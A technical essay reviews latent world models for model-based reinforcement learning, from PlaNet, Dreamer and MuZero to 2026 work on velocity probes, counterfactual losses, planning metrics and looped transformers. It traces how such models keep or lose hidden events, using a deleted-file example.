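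In the paper's comparison, overshooting substantially improved a model with two recurrent networks joined by a random state sequence, and helped several other designs. It slightly lowered the RSSM's scores, plausibly because h already gives the RSSM the long error path that the other designs lacked, though Hafner and colleagues did not test this. The final PlaNet agent uses only the one-step loss. The six tasks also demand little memory, so we can't tell from them whether training on longer predictions helps a model retain hidden events.

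### What Dreamer kept

In *Dream to Control* (2019), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues kept PlaNet's RSSM, decoder and one-step loss for their next agent, Dreamer, and again reported that latent overshooting was unnecessary. They replaced the planner with a policy, a network that chooses actions. Dreamer trains the policy on 15-step trajectories that the model generates from latent states inferred from recorded data. A second network estimates the *value* of a state, the total reward expected from there on. This estimate covers rewards after step 15, so Dreamer can take long-term reward into account with short rollouts. On 20 tasks Dreamer averaged 823 points against PlaNet's 332.

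DreamerV2 replaced the 30 continuous numbers with categorical variables and weighted the two directions of the divergence separately, so that the prediction moves towards the inferred state faster than the inferred state moves towards the prediction (*MuDreamer*, 2024). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) then introduced DreamerV3, which worked on more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments that test memory and spatial reasoning, it did better after 100 million frames than earlier agents did after a billion steps.

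DreamerV3 doesn't penalize divergence below 1 nat in a step, to keep the model from making its states easy to predict by leaving information out of them. If a model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question equal probability, the answer adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, of divergence. So if the missing file is the only surprise in a step, a model that forgot the setting can predict 50-50 without a divergence penalty. The fact does add to the penalty in a step that already contains more than 1 nat of other surprises. The reward and value losses also shape the latent state, so they may teach the model to keep the fact if the file affects the reward.

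*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) traces another weakness of the RSSM to its encoder, which infers each state from the past and the current image and cannot revise it in light of later evidence. In the paper's example, someone says there is a hamster in a box, and then a cat jumps out. A model that could revise its earlier belief would conclude that the person had lied, but the RSSM cannot, so it learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Similarly, a model that wrongly believes a file still exists could learn that files sometimes vanish when someone tries to read them.

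They confirmed the effect on a linear system with four variables, where the RSSM's loss led to far too much noise in the learned transition. Their analysis leaves out the RSSM's deterministic part. Exaggerated noise seems to make agents more robust in nearly deterministic tasks, which fits the suggestion about safety margins. It hurts them when objects block the view or observations go missing. An alternative model that revises past beliefs beat the RSSM on those tasks and matched it on the standard ones.

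### Longer predictions and better maps

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) tested memory more directly in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*. They argue that in a realistic 3D world, the last few frames almost determine the next one, so a next-step predictor that has those frames barely needs the agent's memory, and almost no error signal reaches that memory. But the agent's view 12 steps later, after it turns a corner, depends on the layout of the place.

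Their agent has a recurrent network that reads every frame and updates a vector b_t, meant to serve as a belief state. A second recurrent network, called SimCore, starts from b_t and receives only the agent's actions:

s₀ = b_t,  s_{k+1} = RNN(s_k, a_{t+k})

For each recorded stretch, training picks six random starting points and two later frames for each starting point, and a generative model must predict those frames from SimCore's state. The frames in between are never decoded, which makes this an early case of deferred decoding. The agent runs only 20 to 40 percent slower than one without the model. The paper gives 4 to 32 steps as typical maximum prediction lengths, but its experiment settings list 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12. The agent uses SimCore only to train b_t, not to plan.

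To find out what b_t contained, Gregor and colleagues built a city of randomly placed coloured blocks and trained a separate network to draw a map from b_t. This network could not influence b_t. Buildings appeared on the map as the agent saw them and stayed there after they left its view. For every type of loss they tried, longer predictions improved both the map and the estimate of the agent's position, up to a certain length.

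The results also depended on the loss. Models trained with a contrastive loss, which only requires picking the right frame from a set of candidates, located the agent best but produced poor maps, probably because the agent's position is enough to tell the candidates apart. The generative loss gave the best maps and gained the most from longer predictions. A deterministic predictor gained less, as Gregor and colleagues had expected, because many different distant frames are possible and it can output only one.

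The largest improvement they illustrate is a fall in map error from about 160, for a contrastive model with a prediction length of 1, to about 117, for a generative model with a length of 12. The second model also had an added memory that stores past information in compressed form, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction length. Their curves for each model separate the effects better, and longer predictions still help there.

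In DeepMind Lab, adding SimCore let agents learn from much less data. Training on longer predictions again improved the agents' maps but not their scores, perhaps because landmarks on the horizon let an agent navigate without a map. On a larger natural terrain, an agent with a plain recurrent network formed a map, but its memory of a place faded the longer that place stayed out of view. Training on 12-step predictions evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will remember a fact for hundreds of steps.

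### MuZero and its five latent steps

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced at DeepMind, dropped the prediction of observations altogether. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched through possible moves with a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero searches with a learned model:

z₀ = E(o₁, …, o_t)

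r_k, z_k = f(z_{k−1}, a_k)

p_k, v_k = P(z_k)

The encoder E turns past observations into a latent state. The transition f takes the latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and the immediate reward r_k. The function P predicts the policy p_k (how promising each next move looks) and the value v_k from the latent state, and the model has no decoder.

In training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, encodes it, and applies f five times with the actions that the player really took. No new observation enters along the way. The loss adds up the errors in reward, value and policy at the start and after each step:

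Σ_k [ reward error + value error + policy error ],  k = 0, …, 5

The last term in the loss is a small penalty on the size of the weights. The true reward comes from the recording, and the policy target is the outcome of the search at that position. In board games the value target is the final result. In Atari video games it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate ten steps later. The error signal runs back through all five steps to the encoder, so MuZero trains on chains of latent predictions, unlike PlaNet's final agent.

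The model therefore does not have to reconstruct backgrounds, and its latent state does not need to resemble the true state. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without knowing the rules. It beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, it also performed as well as a perfect simulator when it searched for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. On Atari, performance levelled off at about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly, probably because the learned model was less accurate there.

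MuZero needed a lot of data. It learned from 20 billion frames per Atari game, though a more data-efficient variant used 200 million. Training Dreamer's representation on rewards alone did not work well enough, although that test lacked MuZero's value and policy targets. DreamerV3 still relies mostly on reconstructing its inputs. An image gives thousands of numbers to learn from at each step, whereas a game may give one reward every few hundred steps.

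### Which hidden events MuZero can drop

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for models like MuZero's. Let v be a function that assigns a value to each state, and π a policy. The *Bellman update* replaces the value of a state s with the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

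(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for given sets of policies and value functions, if it produces the same update as the environment for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out.

In the terminal session, suppose that the agent earns a point for reading the file successfully. A model that ignores the deletion is value equivalent for the set of policies that never read the file, because it predicts all their rewards correctly. It stops being value equivalent once the set includes a policy that reads the file, because it predicts a point that the agent won't receive. MuZero may therefore lose any hidden event that changes no reward, value or policy in the games it plays. This loss is harmless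 for the current task and leaves the model more capacity for everything else it has to predict. If the task changes so that the file matters, the model has to learn about deletions from new experience.

For events that do affect the reward, a value loss has an advantage over observation losses. The deletion leaves the next screen unchanged but immediately lowers the expected future reward. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero uses on Atari, losing a point at a read 150 steps later still lowers the value by 0.64 points. The value loss can therefore train the model to register the event as it happens. In board games, MuZero trains the value at every position directly on the final result, so the signal reaches each position however long the game is.

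On Atari, each value target covers only ten steps and then relies on the model's own estimate. The effect of the missing point would therefore have to propagate back from the read in about 15 stages, and the latent state would have to distinguish the two cases at each stage. MuZero's encoder can't do that for an event 150 steps old, because it receives only the last 32 frames and actions.

Schrittwieser and colleagues handled hidden state in their games by choosing what the encoder receives. The Atari encoder receives past actions as well as frames because an action may have no visible effect. For chess, they extended the input from 8 past positions to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and the board doesn't show that count, so each such move is a small hidden event. The designers could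 tell from this rule exactly how much history is enough, but few environments have such a rule.

### Dreamer agents without a decoder

Several recent agents are attempts to combine the two lines of work. They keep Dreamer's RSSM but remove the image decoder, which spends capacity on textures and backgrounds. Progress was slow at first, and *Contrastive World Models* (2026) notes that the contrastive version of the original Dreamer performed worse than the pixel-reconstruction version on most tasks.

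Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, argue that many decoder-free losses match the latent state with the *current* image only, which gives the model little reason to remember. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, has to predict the next one. The encoder turns each image into a vector, the embedding. A small transformer reads the latent states and actions up to step t and predicts the embedding of the image at t+1. The loss then computes, over a batch of examples, the correlation C_ij between coordinate i of the predictions and coordinate j of the true embeddings:

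Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ · Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first sum pushes each predicted coordinate to rise and fall with its true counterpart. The second, with weight λ, discourages different coordinates from carrying the same information. The first sum also penalizes an encoder that gives every image the same embedding, because constant embeddings have no correlations.

Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four DeepMind Lab tasks in which the agent has to remember objects and the layout of rooms. NE-Dreamer clearly outscored DreamerV3 and two decoder-free agents on all four, over five training runs each, with 50 million steps and 12 million parameters for every agent. On 20 standard robot-control tasks it roughly matched them. They then trained a decoder on the frozen latent states. Objects that mattered for the task stayed visible in images decoded from NE-Dreamer's states, but in those from DreamerV3's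 they appeared and then faded, even though the scene had not changed.

On these memory tasks, nearly all the improvement disappeared when the transformer had to match the current embedding instead of the next. Performance also collapsed when the transformer was removed. Changing the target by one step therefore made a large difference, without a longer rollout in training.

It is less clear why the method works. The transformer can look up earlier latent states, so it could predict the next embedding from an old state even if the current one had lost the information needed. But the policy receives only the current latent state, and it still improved. Error signals from the transformer evidently help the RSSM keep information, but the experiments don't show for how long. All four tasks also depend more on layout than on fine visual detail, and Bredis and colleagues leave open whether the method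 can match reconstruction where detail matters. They add that the transformer could support predictions several steps ahead, as in latent overshooting, but the version of NE-Dreamer they tested predicts only the next embedding.

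## Planning from images: hidden velocity and hidden contact

MuZero's designers could work out from the rules of chess how much history the encoder needed. A robot that plans from camera images has no such rules, and a single image leaves out facts that determine what happens next, such as velocity and contact that the camera can't see. A still picture of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its direction or speed. Velocity affects the very next image, so two images can reveal it, just as two readings were enough for the rotating point. A push that moves an object behind a screen is more like the deleted file, because it may not change any image until the robot reaches for the object.

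### Two conditions for a latent model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set two conditions for a good latent model. The first concerns the transition. Predicting from an encoded state must give the same result as taking the real step and encoding what follows:

f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

The second concerns the encoder. If two moments have the same latent state, they must also have the same true state:

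z_t = z′_u implies s_t = s′_u

An encoder that turns every image into the same vector meets the first condition perfectly and fails the second. The first can also fail when the second holds, for example when the encoder outputs the exact positions and velocities but the transition network has learned the wrong physics. Together, the two conditions are stricter than any single task requires, since a value-equivalent model can drop whatever doesn't affect the reward. But a model that meets both can be used for any task in the same environment.

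Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, doing the same with a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-link arm to a target (Reacher). TD-MPC2 has no decoder and shapes its latent state with rewards, values and a loss on the next latent state. LeWorldModel learns from recordings without rewards, only by predicting the next latent state, and a separate planner then uses the trained model. They trained each system separately on the simulator's true state, which includes velocities, and on images.

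To check the first condition, they ran each model on its own predictions and compared the resulting latent states with those its encoder produced from the real observations. They scored the match as the share of variance explained, so 100 percent is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. To check the second, they froze each model and trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to recover each physical quantity from the latent state. They report a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers.

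### Velocity from images

The probes recovered positions well, with errors of 0 to 7 percent in most cases and little difference between models trained on states and models trained on images. Velocity errors were 3 to 22 percent, and were much higher for the models trained on images. Rollouts from images also drifted from the real trajectory sooner, within 30 steps on CartPole for all three systems.

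A rough calculation shows why velocity is harder to estimate than position. Suppose the pole is 20 pixels long in the image and turns at 90 degrees per second. Its tip moves about 0.6 pixels in the 0.02 seconds between two frames. If an encoder misplaces the tip by a fifth of a pixel in one frame, its estimate of the position is still almost exactly right, but its estimate of the speed is off by about a third.

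To find out how much of the problem came from hidden velocity, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the image models on CartPole and supplied the true velocities of the cart and pole with each image. During a test rollout, the model received the velocities only at the start. As a further control, they cut the usual three images of context to one. Each cell gives the rollout score at 10 steps, followed by the probe's velocity error, both in percent.

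| Input | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Three images | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Three images and true velocity | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| One image | 27.7 / 131 | 79.4 / 130 |
| One image and true velocity | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

With one image, the latent state holds no usable velocity, as the argument about single readings predicts. Adding the true velocity corrects the latent state and most of TD-MPC2's 10-step rollout. The test episodes start almost at rest, so the starting velocity alone probably explains little of this gain. The added velocity also improves every encoded target the model learns to predict during training, which may matter more.

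DreamerV3's rollout score fell from 63.8 to 37.9 when the researchers added the velocity, perhaps because the RSSM received it when inferring a state from an image but not when predicting one. Given one image and the true velocity, TD-MPC2's rollout score still fell from 79.5 at 10 steps to 5.0 at 30.

A model can also fail when its input fully determines the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the five true state variables of CartPole, scrambled by up to three layers of a fixed, invertible network. LeWorldModel solved the task with the raw state or one layer of scrambling, but not with two or three.

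Separately, *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) tested TD-MPC2 on a pendulum and found that its rollouts matched the simulator only under some conditions, most consistently at 10 steps. The test translates latent states into observations with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), so it may underrate a model that encodes motion nonlinearly.

### Why the reward can look fine

On CartPole with images, TD-MPC2 earns about as much reward as it does with true states, even though its rollouts are poor, because it plans only three steps ahead. A learned value function estimates the reward after that, a learned policy suggests good actions, and a new image corrects the latent state before every decision. The reward therefore measures how well these parts work together, not how accurate long rollouts are.

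To test the dynamics alone, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with TD-MPC2's frozen transition model. The planner used a probe to decode the latent states and scored each predicted state by its distance from the goal. Swinging a pole up this way takes a plan of at least 20 to 50 steps. Models trained on true states recovered their usual reward of about 900 out of 1,000, while those trained on images levelled off at about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough, and both kinds of model solved the task.

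LeWorldModel has no reward-trained parts to compensate for a bad rollout, so rollout errors directly affect its planning. Its CartPole reward was 757 with true states and 151 with three images. Adding the true velocity raised its 10-step rollout score to 99.6 but its reward only to 178, which suggests that accuracy over 10 or even 30 steps is not enough to plan the whole swing.

The mismatch also appeared in a much larger TD-MPC2 model that had learned 30 tasks from true states. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and the rollout score at 30 steps was −0.11, and on several walking tasks the model earned almost maximal reward with a rollout score near zero. So a high reward is weak evidence that the model predicts well, at least when a value function estimates rewards in the distant future.

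### The latent rollout loss and its targets

If rollouts are poor, training on rollouts is the natural remedy. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) writes out the two losses that several planners of this kind use. They start from a recorded clip of T observations, which the encoder turns into latent states z₁ to z_T. For the teacher-forced loss, the model predicts each latent state from all the encoded ones before it:

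ẑ_{k+1} = f(z₁, …, z_k; a₁, …, a_k)

L_tf = 1/(T−1) · Σ_k ‖ẑ_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖₁,  k = 1, …, T−1

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. For the latent rollout loss, the model starts from z₁ and applies itself to its own output until it has used the first j actions:

L_roll = Σ_j ‖f(z₁; a₁, …, a_j) − z_{j+1}‖₁,  j = 2, …, T−1

The full loss is a weighted sum of the teacher-forcing and rollout losses, and the weights differ between planners. VJEPA2-AC, which controls a real robot arm, weights them equally on clips of 16 frames. DINO-WM uses teacher forcing alone on clips of four frames. PLDM, which navigates mazes, uses the rollout loss alone over 14 steps.

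The targets z_{j+1} in both formulas are encoded observations, so the rollout loss has the same limitation as PlaNet's latent overshooting. If the encoder's output is the same whether or not a push moved an object behind a screen, a model that ignores the push can reach a loss of zero. The rollout loss trains Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's first condition, consistency, but does not require their second. The row for LeWorldModel with one image shows the difference on CartPole, where the rollout score was 79.4 percent but the latent state contained no usable velocity.

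Velocity is a milder case because it changes later targets, so a model that lacks it has a higher loss. Whether training on that loss can recover velocity depends on the encoder. VJEPA2-AC and DINO-WM freeze their pretrained image encoders, so no loss on the transition can add information to the latent states. PLDM trains its encoder together with the transition, so the rollout loss can favor features that help predict later frames. But the encoder can also lower the loss by dropping features that are hard to predict, so PLDM needs extra loss terms to keep the latent states from collapsing.

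Under teacher forcing, the model can infer velocity by comparing z₁ with z₂. The rollout starts from z₁ alone, so if z₁ comes from a single image, the model has to predict motion without velocity, as DPWM would if the cheetah's velocities were missing. More rollout steps increase the penalty for the missing velocity but don't supply it.

### A push behind a screen

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, change the training signal to address a failure they call *counterfactual collapse*. Two action sequences from the same starting point have different consequences, but the model predicts almost identical latent states for them because the images look alike. A planner using such a model cannot identify which push leaves the hidden object within reach.

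Their model is an RSSM like PlaNet's, with an added loss. From each starting point, training takes 64 alternative sequences of eight actions. Half come from the current policy, a quarter are random and the rest come from recordings. The model rolls each sequence out in latent space without any new observation, and a small network compresses rollout i into a vector c_i. Each rollout also has an outcome label, such as the final position of the hidden object. The loss is

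L_cf = −Σ_i log [ Σ_{j∈P(i)} exp(sim(c_i, c_j)/τ) / Σ_{j∈P(i)∪N(i)} exp(sim(c_i, c_j)/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of rollouts with the same outcome as rollout i, and N(i) is a set of rollouts with different outcomes. sim measures how similar two vectors are, and the constant τ, here 0.07, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

With one rollout that has the same outcome and 16 that have different outcomes, the fraction is 1/17 and the loss is 2.83 if c_i is equally similar to all 17. If the 16 are less similar by 0.2, the loss falls to 0.65, and at a difference of 0.4 it is 0.05. The loss therefore pushes apart rollouts with different consequences and pulls together rollouts with the same consequence, whatever the images look like. Because c_i is computed from the rollout, the loss trains the transition network as well as the encoder. After training, the planner discards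 the compressing network and uses the reshaped latent states.

The choice of different-outcome rollouts matters a great deal. Zhou and Zhang look for hard cases, including rollouts that take different actions from the same starting point, rollouts that look alike but end in different true states, and rollouts whose predicted values differ even though the model's reconstruction error stays low.

The model was tested on three simulated tasks. In Occluded Push, a robot has to push an object into a goal region while a screen may hide the object, and a push that hits may produce the same image as one that misses. In Aliased Maze, corridors in different parts of the maze look nearly the same, so the agent has to remember which one it entered. In Deferred Kitchen, early actions decide whether later steps of a routine are still possible, often with no immediate visible sign.

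The table gives success rates in percent for the first two tasks. The last column gives the share of failed Deferred Kitchen episodes in which the planner exploited a model error by choosing a plan with a high predicted value but a low real one.

| Model | Occluded Push | Aliased Maze | Exploited errors, Deferred Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM trained mainly on image reconstruction | 47.8 | 52.4 | 31.5 |
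| Strongest comparison (similar to TD-MPC) | 65.1 | 67.3 | 18.4 |
| Counterfactual model, random different-outcome rollouts | 68.1 | 70.6 | 15.4 |
| Counterfactual model, no look-alike rollouts | 67.5 | 69.1 | 16.8 |
| Full counterfactual model | 74.6 | 78.9 | 9.7 |

Without the look-alike rollouts, most of the gain over the strongest baseline disappears, which fits the idea that ordinary training merges futures that look the same. When Zhou and Zhang made the maze corridors harder to tell apart, every model got worse, but at the hardest setting theirs succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the strongest baseline.

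### Labels that only a simulator has

The outcome labels come from the simulator's internal state. The label is the hidden object's true position relative to the goal in Occluded Push, the number of the cell where the agent ends up in Aliased Maze, and a list of the later steps that are still possible in Deferred Kitchen. Training uses these labels to decide which rollouts to separate, but the deployed planner never receives them. In the terminal example, the equivalent would be telling the model, right after the script ran, whether the file still existed.

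The labels give the counterfactual model information that no other model in the comparison had, which may explain some of its advantage. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they did not train a competing model with the same labels. As an indirect test, they removed an extra network that predicts the label directly and kept the contrastive loss. Success fell by 3.8 points on Occluded Push and 5.4 on Aliased Maze, but the model trained with the contrastive loss alone still beat the strongest competing model. They did not test the label-predicting network without the contrastive loss.

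For work outside a simulator, Zhou and Zhang suggest object trackers, touch sensors, simple tests of whether a task has succeeded, or human labels. Each of these has to detect the event that the camera missed. A touch sensor on the gripper may do that for a push, but a tracker that relies on the same camera won't. Recorded data contains only one action sequence after each moment, so to label the alternatives, a researcher has to return the environment to the same state and try them. This is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real table. It may also be easier in a software environment, where a program can restore a saved session and check whether a file exists without showing the agent the answer.

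Without such a signal, the contrastive loss has nothing to separate, so the model can learn about the push only from recordings in which the object later comes into view, and only if training connects that view to the push.

### Lower prediction error, same control

Even a model with the right information can have a low prediction error and plan badly. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, explain this with a short theorem. Let D(u) be the true distance from the goal after plan u, and D̂(u) the distance that the model predicts. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest D̂, while the best plan is u*. Then

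D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 · max_u |D̂(u) − D(u)|

Suppose that plan A ends 3 cm from the goal and plan B ends 5 cm away. A model that is off by at most 1 cm could predict 4 cm for both, and the planner might then choose B, which is 2 cm worse. The loss can be twice the model's maximum error because the model can overestimate A's distance and underestimate B's.

The maximum in the formula runs over every plan the planner considers, whereas a validation loss averages over recorded data. A search that tries thousands of action sequences will include some that lead to states unlike any in the recordings. Because it selects the plan with the best predicted outcome, it tends to find plans that the model wrongly rates as good. If the recordings cover the states the planner reaches, the average error is more informative, because it also limits the error on those states.

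You et al. trained models on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Three models that differed only in their random starting weights had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, and their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 percent. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for validation loss and 0.62 for a measure of rollout accuracy on the states that the planner reaches. Within one run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded 90 percent of the time, while the one saved an epoch earlier succeeded 98 percent.

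These losses were all low and close together, so the result doesn't mean that a far worse predictor would plan equally well. Training on rollouts instead of single steps raised average success on Push-T from 84.7 to 91.3 percent, but each method had three runs and one of the single-step runs was weak, so the difference may be partly luck. On an easier navigation task, the two methods did equally well. *world2vec* (2026) also reports that rollout accuracy does not track planning success for LeWorldModel. It does for the paper's own model, and the paper tentatively attributes this to training on several steps and to the form of the model's transition function.

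Sometimes better forecasts can't improve control because it is already as good as the planner allows. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, an extra loss on decoded rollouts extended accurate forecasts of the 64-number field from 3.87 to 6.97 time units. On pendulum and cart tasks, the same loss made little difference to control once both versions had the same number of training updates. With the full data, both versions also did about as well as a planner that used the true dynamics.

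The planner's objective can also cause failures. VJEPA2-AC failed in every attempt to pick up a cup or a box and place it elsewhere when given only an image of the goal. The arm first has to move towards the object, which takes it further from the goal image, so the search rejects such plans. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gave the same model an image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, and it then succeeded 80 percent of the time with both objects. The paper's own system adds a second model that predicts up to four seconds ahead in one jump and uses its predictions as intermediate goals. This system succeeded 70 percent of the time with the cup and 60 percent with the box. Beyond about 1.5 seconds, one jump was more accurate than a chain of short steps, as with direct prediction on the simulated robots.

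Two points on either side of a wall look nearly identical and may have similar latent states, so a planner that minimizes latent distance can steer the agent into the wall. RC-aux, the method in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, changes what latent distance means by replacing LeWorldModel's one-step loss with a latent rollout loss and adding a small network that estimates whether one latent state is reachable from another within h steps. The network's labels come from ordinary recordings. If one frame came 12 steps after another, the pair is labeled reachable for h = 15 and unreachable for h = 5.

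On a task with a wall, LeWorldModel with extra training succeeded 52.8 percent of the time. Adding the rollout loss alone raised this to 69.6 percent, adding the reachability labels alone raised it to 60.0 percent, and adding both raised it to 74.8 percent. The complete method, whose planner also uses the reachability estimate to score plans, reached 83.6 percent. On a task with two rooms, the rollout loss added only 1.6 points and the reachability labels added 7.6. On Push-T, the complete method did not improve the success rate.

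These labels don't require a simulator, but they can't replace Zhou and Zhang's. A recording shows which *images* followed which, and the reachability network compares encoded images. If a short route between two images never appears in the recordings, the network will treat them as far apart. And if the encoder gives the same latent state whether or not a push has moved the hidden object out of reach, the network must give the same output in both cases.

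## Looped World Models: decoding only the last step

A planner that scores only the end of a plan doesn't need the intermediate observations. In *Looped World Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) proposed skipping them. Their model, LoopWM, encodes one observation, advances a latent state through a sequence of actions, and decodes a single observation at the end.

Decoding only the last step looks promising for hidden events. The encoded targets of a latent rollout loss don't show these events, but LoopWM's main target is the last observation, which may be the first to show what happened. However, the mechanism meant to keep LoopWM's long rollouts stable also shrinks whatever the latent state stores, so the event may be lost before the last step.

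### Passes within a step, actions across steps

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights. A looped transformer runs the same few layers several times, so it can compute for longer without more weights. LoopWM, which has about a billion weights, uses a looped transformer as its transition function.

To predict the effect of one action, a few ordinary layers first combine the latent state and the action into a signal u. The looped layers then refine a working state over T passes:

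z^(t+1) = A·z^(t) + B·u + R(z^(t), u),  t = 0, …, T−1

The *retention matrix* A sets how much of the working state survives each pass. B adds the signal u again at every pass, and R stands for attention and the other nonlinear parts of the layers. A few final layers turn z^(T) into the next latent state. The passes only refine the estimate of what one action does, and no time goes by in the environment between them. Training draws T at random for each sequence. In use, a small gate can end the loop early, so an object in free flight might take one pass and a collision many.

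The outer loop runs over the actions. Superscripts count passes and subscripts count actions:

z₀ = E(o₀)

z_{k+1} = f(z_k, a_k),  k = 0, …, K−1

ô_K, r̂_K, ĉ_K = D(z_K)

Here f is the whole inner loop, r̂ is the predicted reward and ĉ predicts whether the episode continues. Five actions with eight passes per action require one encoding, forty runs of the looped layers and one decoding in total. The per-step baseline runs the decoder after every action, so it decodes five times.

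The baseline never feeds its decoded observations back into the rollout. With the same weights, both versions would therefore make identical final predictions, so any gain in accuracy has to come from training. Deferring decoding would save only four runs of the decoder, which take little compute if the decoder is the set of small networks that Lu and colleagues describe. Their estimate that planning could need up to a hundred times less computation relies mostly on the early exit.

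### Why defer, and what training rewards

Lu and colleagues argue that per-step decoding uses the latent state's capacity on the details of every intermediate observation, even when the planner needs only the last. That fits the terminal session, where a small layout detail affected the loss more than the setting that determined what happened to the file. They also argue that decoding interrupts the model's reasoning across the action sequence, and they cite language models that reason better when they postpone their output. This argument is weaker, because the baseline's decoder reads the latent state but does not change it. Decoding can interfere only through the training gradients, so this argument reduces to the one about capacity.

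The main part of the objective is the *terminal loss*. The model encodes o₀, applies the K recorded actions and pays for its errors at the end:

L_terminal = λ_o·ℓ(ô_K, o_K) + λ_r·ℓ(r̂_K, r_{K−1}) + λ_c·ℓ(ĉ_K, c_{K−1})

The λs weight the three errors. Like the extra loss that nearly doubled the length of the 64-number model's accurate forecasts, this loss trains the decoder on latent states many predicted steps from a real observation. But unlike MuZero, LoopWM does not predict intermediate rewards, so a planner that uses its terminal prediction alone would miss a reward collected halfway through a plan.

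With only a terminal loss, the intermediate latent states could drift into regions that mean nothing. A *consistency loss*, which the paper compares to PlaNet's latent overshooting, ties them to the recording:

L_consist = 1/(K−1) · Σ_k ‖g(z_k) − E(o_k)‖²,  k = 1, …, K−1

The small network g projects the latent state into the space of the encoder's outputs. Training adjusts the prediction towards the encoded observation and keeps the encoding fixed.

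The last term penalizes total movement beyond a budget:

max(0, Σ_k ‖z_{k+1} − z_k‖ − K·C_max)

If C_max is 1 and K is 5, the latent state can travel a total distance of 5 without penalty, in five equal steps or one jump. This keeps the state from drifting too far, but it doesn't limit prediction error much, because two rollouts from the same starting point can each stay within that distance and end up 10 apart. The full objective adds the three terms, with a weight on each of the last two.

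Training starts with rollouts of K = 1 action and adds one action at regular intervals up to a maximum. Starting with a large K would make training unstable, because the gradients have to pass back through K × T runs of the same layers. At K = 1 there are no intermediate states, so the terminal loss is an ordinary one-step loss.

### The deleted file under this objective

In the terminal session, o₀ is the line that shows the setting. The agent runs the script, issues three unrelated commands and then reads the file, so K = 5. The consistency targets are the encodings of the script's empty reply and the three unrelated replies. These targets are the same whether or not the file exists, so losing the setting does not increase the consistency loss. Only the terminal loss, on the reply to the read, can train the model to keep the setting.

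The projection g matters here. If the loss compared z_k itself with the encoding, the latent state would have to match a vector with no trace of the deletion, and remembering would raise the loss. Because g can ignore part of z_k, remembering costs nothing. (If one of the unrelated commands listed the directory, the listing would show that the file was missing, and the consistency loss could then reward the memory too, provided the encoder kept that detail.)

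As with any rollout loss, the rollout length K has to cover the gap between the script and the read. Decoding only the last step also doesn't give the read more weight. In a 200-step session, about one in 180 of the 20-step rollouts ends at the read, which is roughly the read's usual share of the targets. LoopWM has no early signal like MuZero's value loss, which can reflect the deletion as it happens if the file affects the reward.

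To save memory, Lu and colleagues also describe cutting off the gradient about halfway back through each inner loop. If they do this in deferred training too, the error signal from the read can reach earlier actions only through u, not through the state that the retention matrix carries forward.

### Twenty percent after twenty actions

The retention matrix comes from looped language models. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, found that training diverged when the matrix could learn a factor of 1 or more. They made it diagonal and wrote each entry as

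A_ii = exp(−Δ_i · exp(a_i))

which lies between 0 and 1 for any a_i and any positive Δ_i. With this constraint and a normalized input, training converged at all five learning rates they tried, while the unconstrained model converged at only one.

In *Parcae* the loop starts from random noise, so shrinking the starting state does no harm. LoopWM can start the loop from the state left by the previous action, and then the same shrinking weakens its memory. If one number in that state records the deletion and has a retention factor of 0.99 per pass, eight passes leave 92 percent of it. Twenty actions of eight passes leave 0.99^160, or 20 percent, and 150 actions leave about six millionths. Doubling the passes per action would refine the state further but leave only 4 percent after twenty actions.

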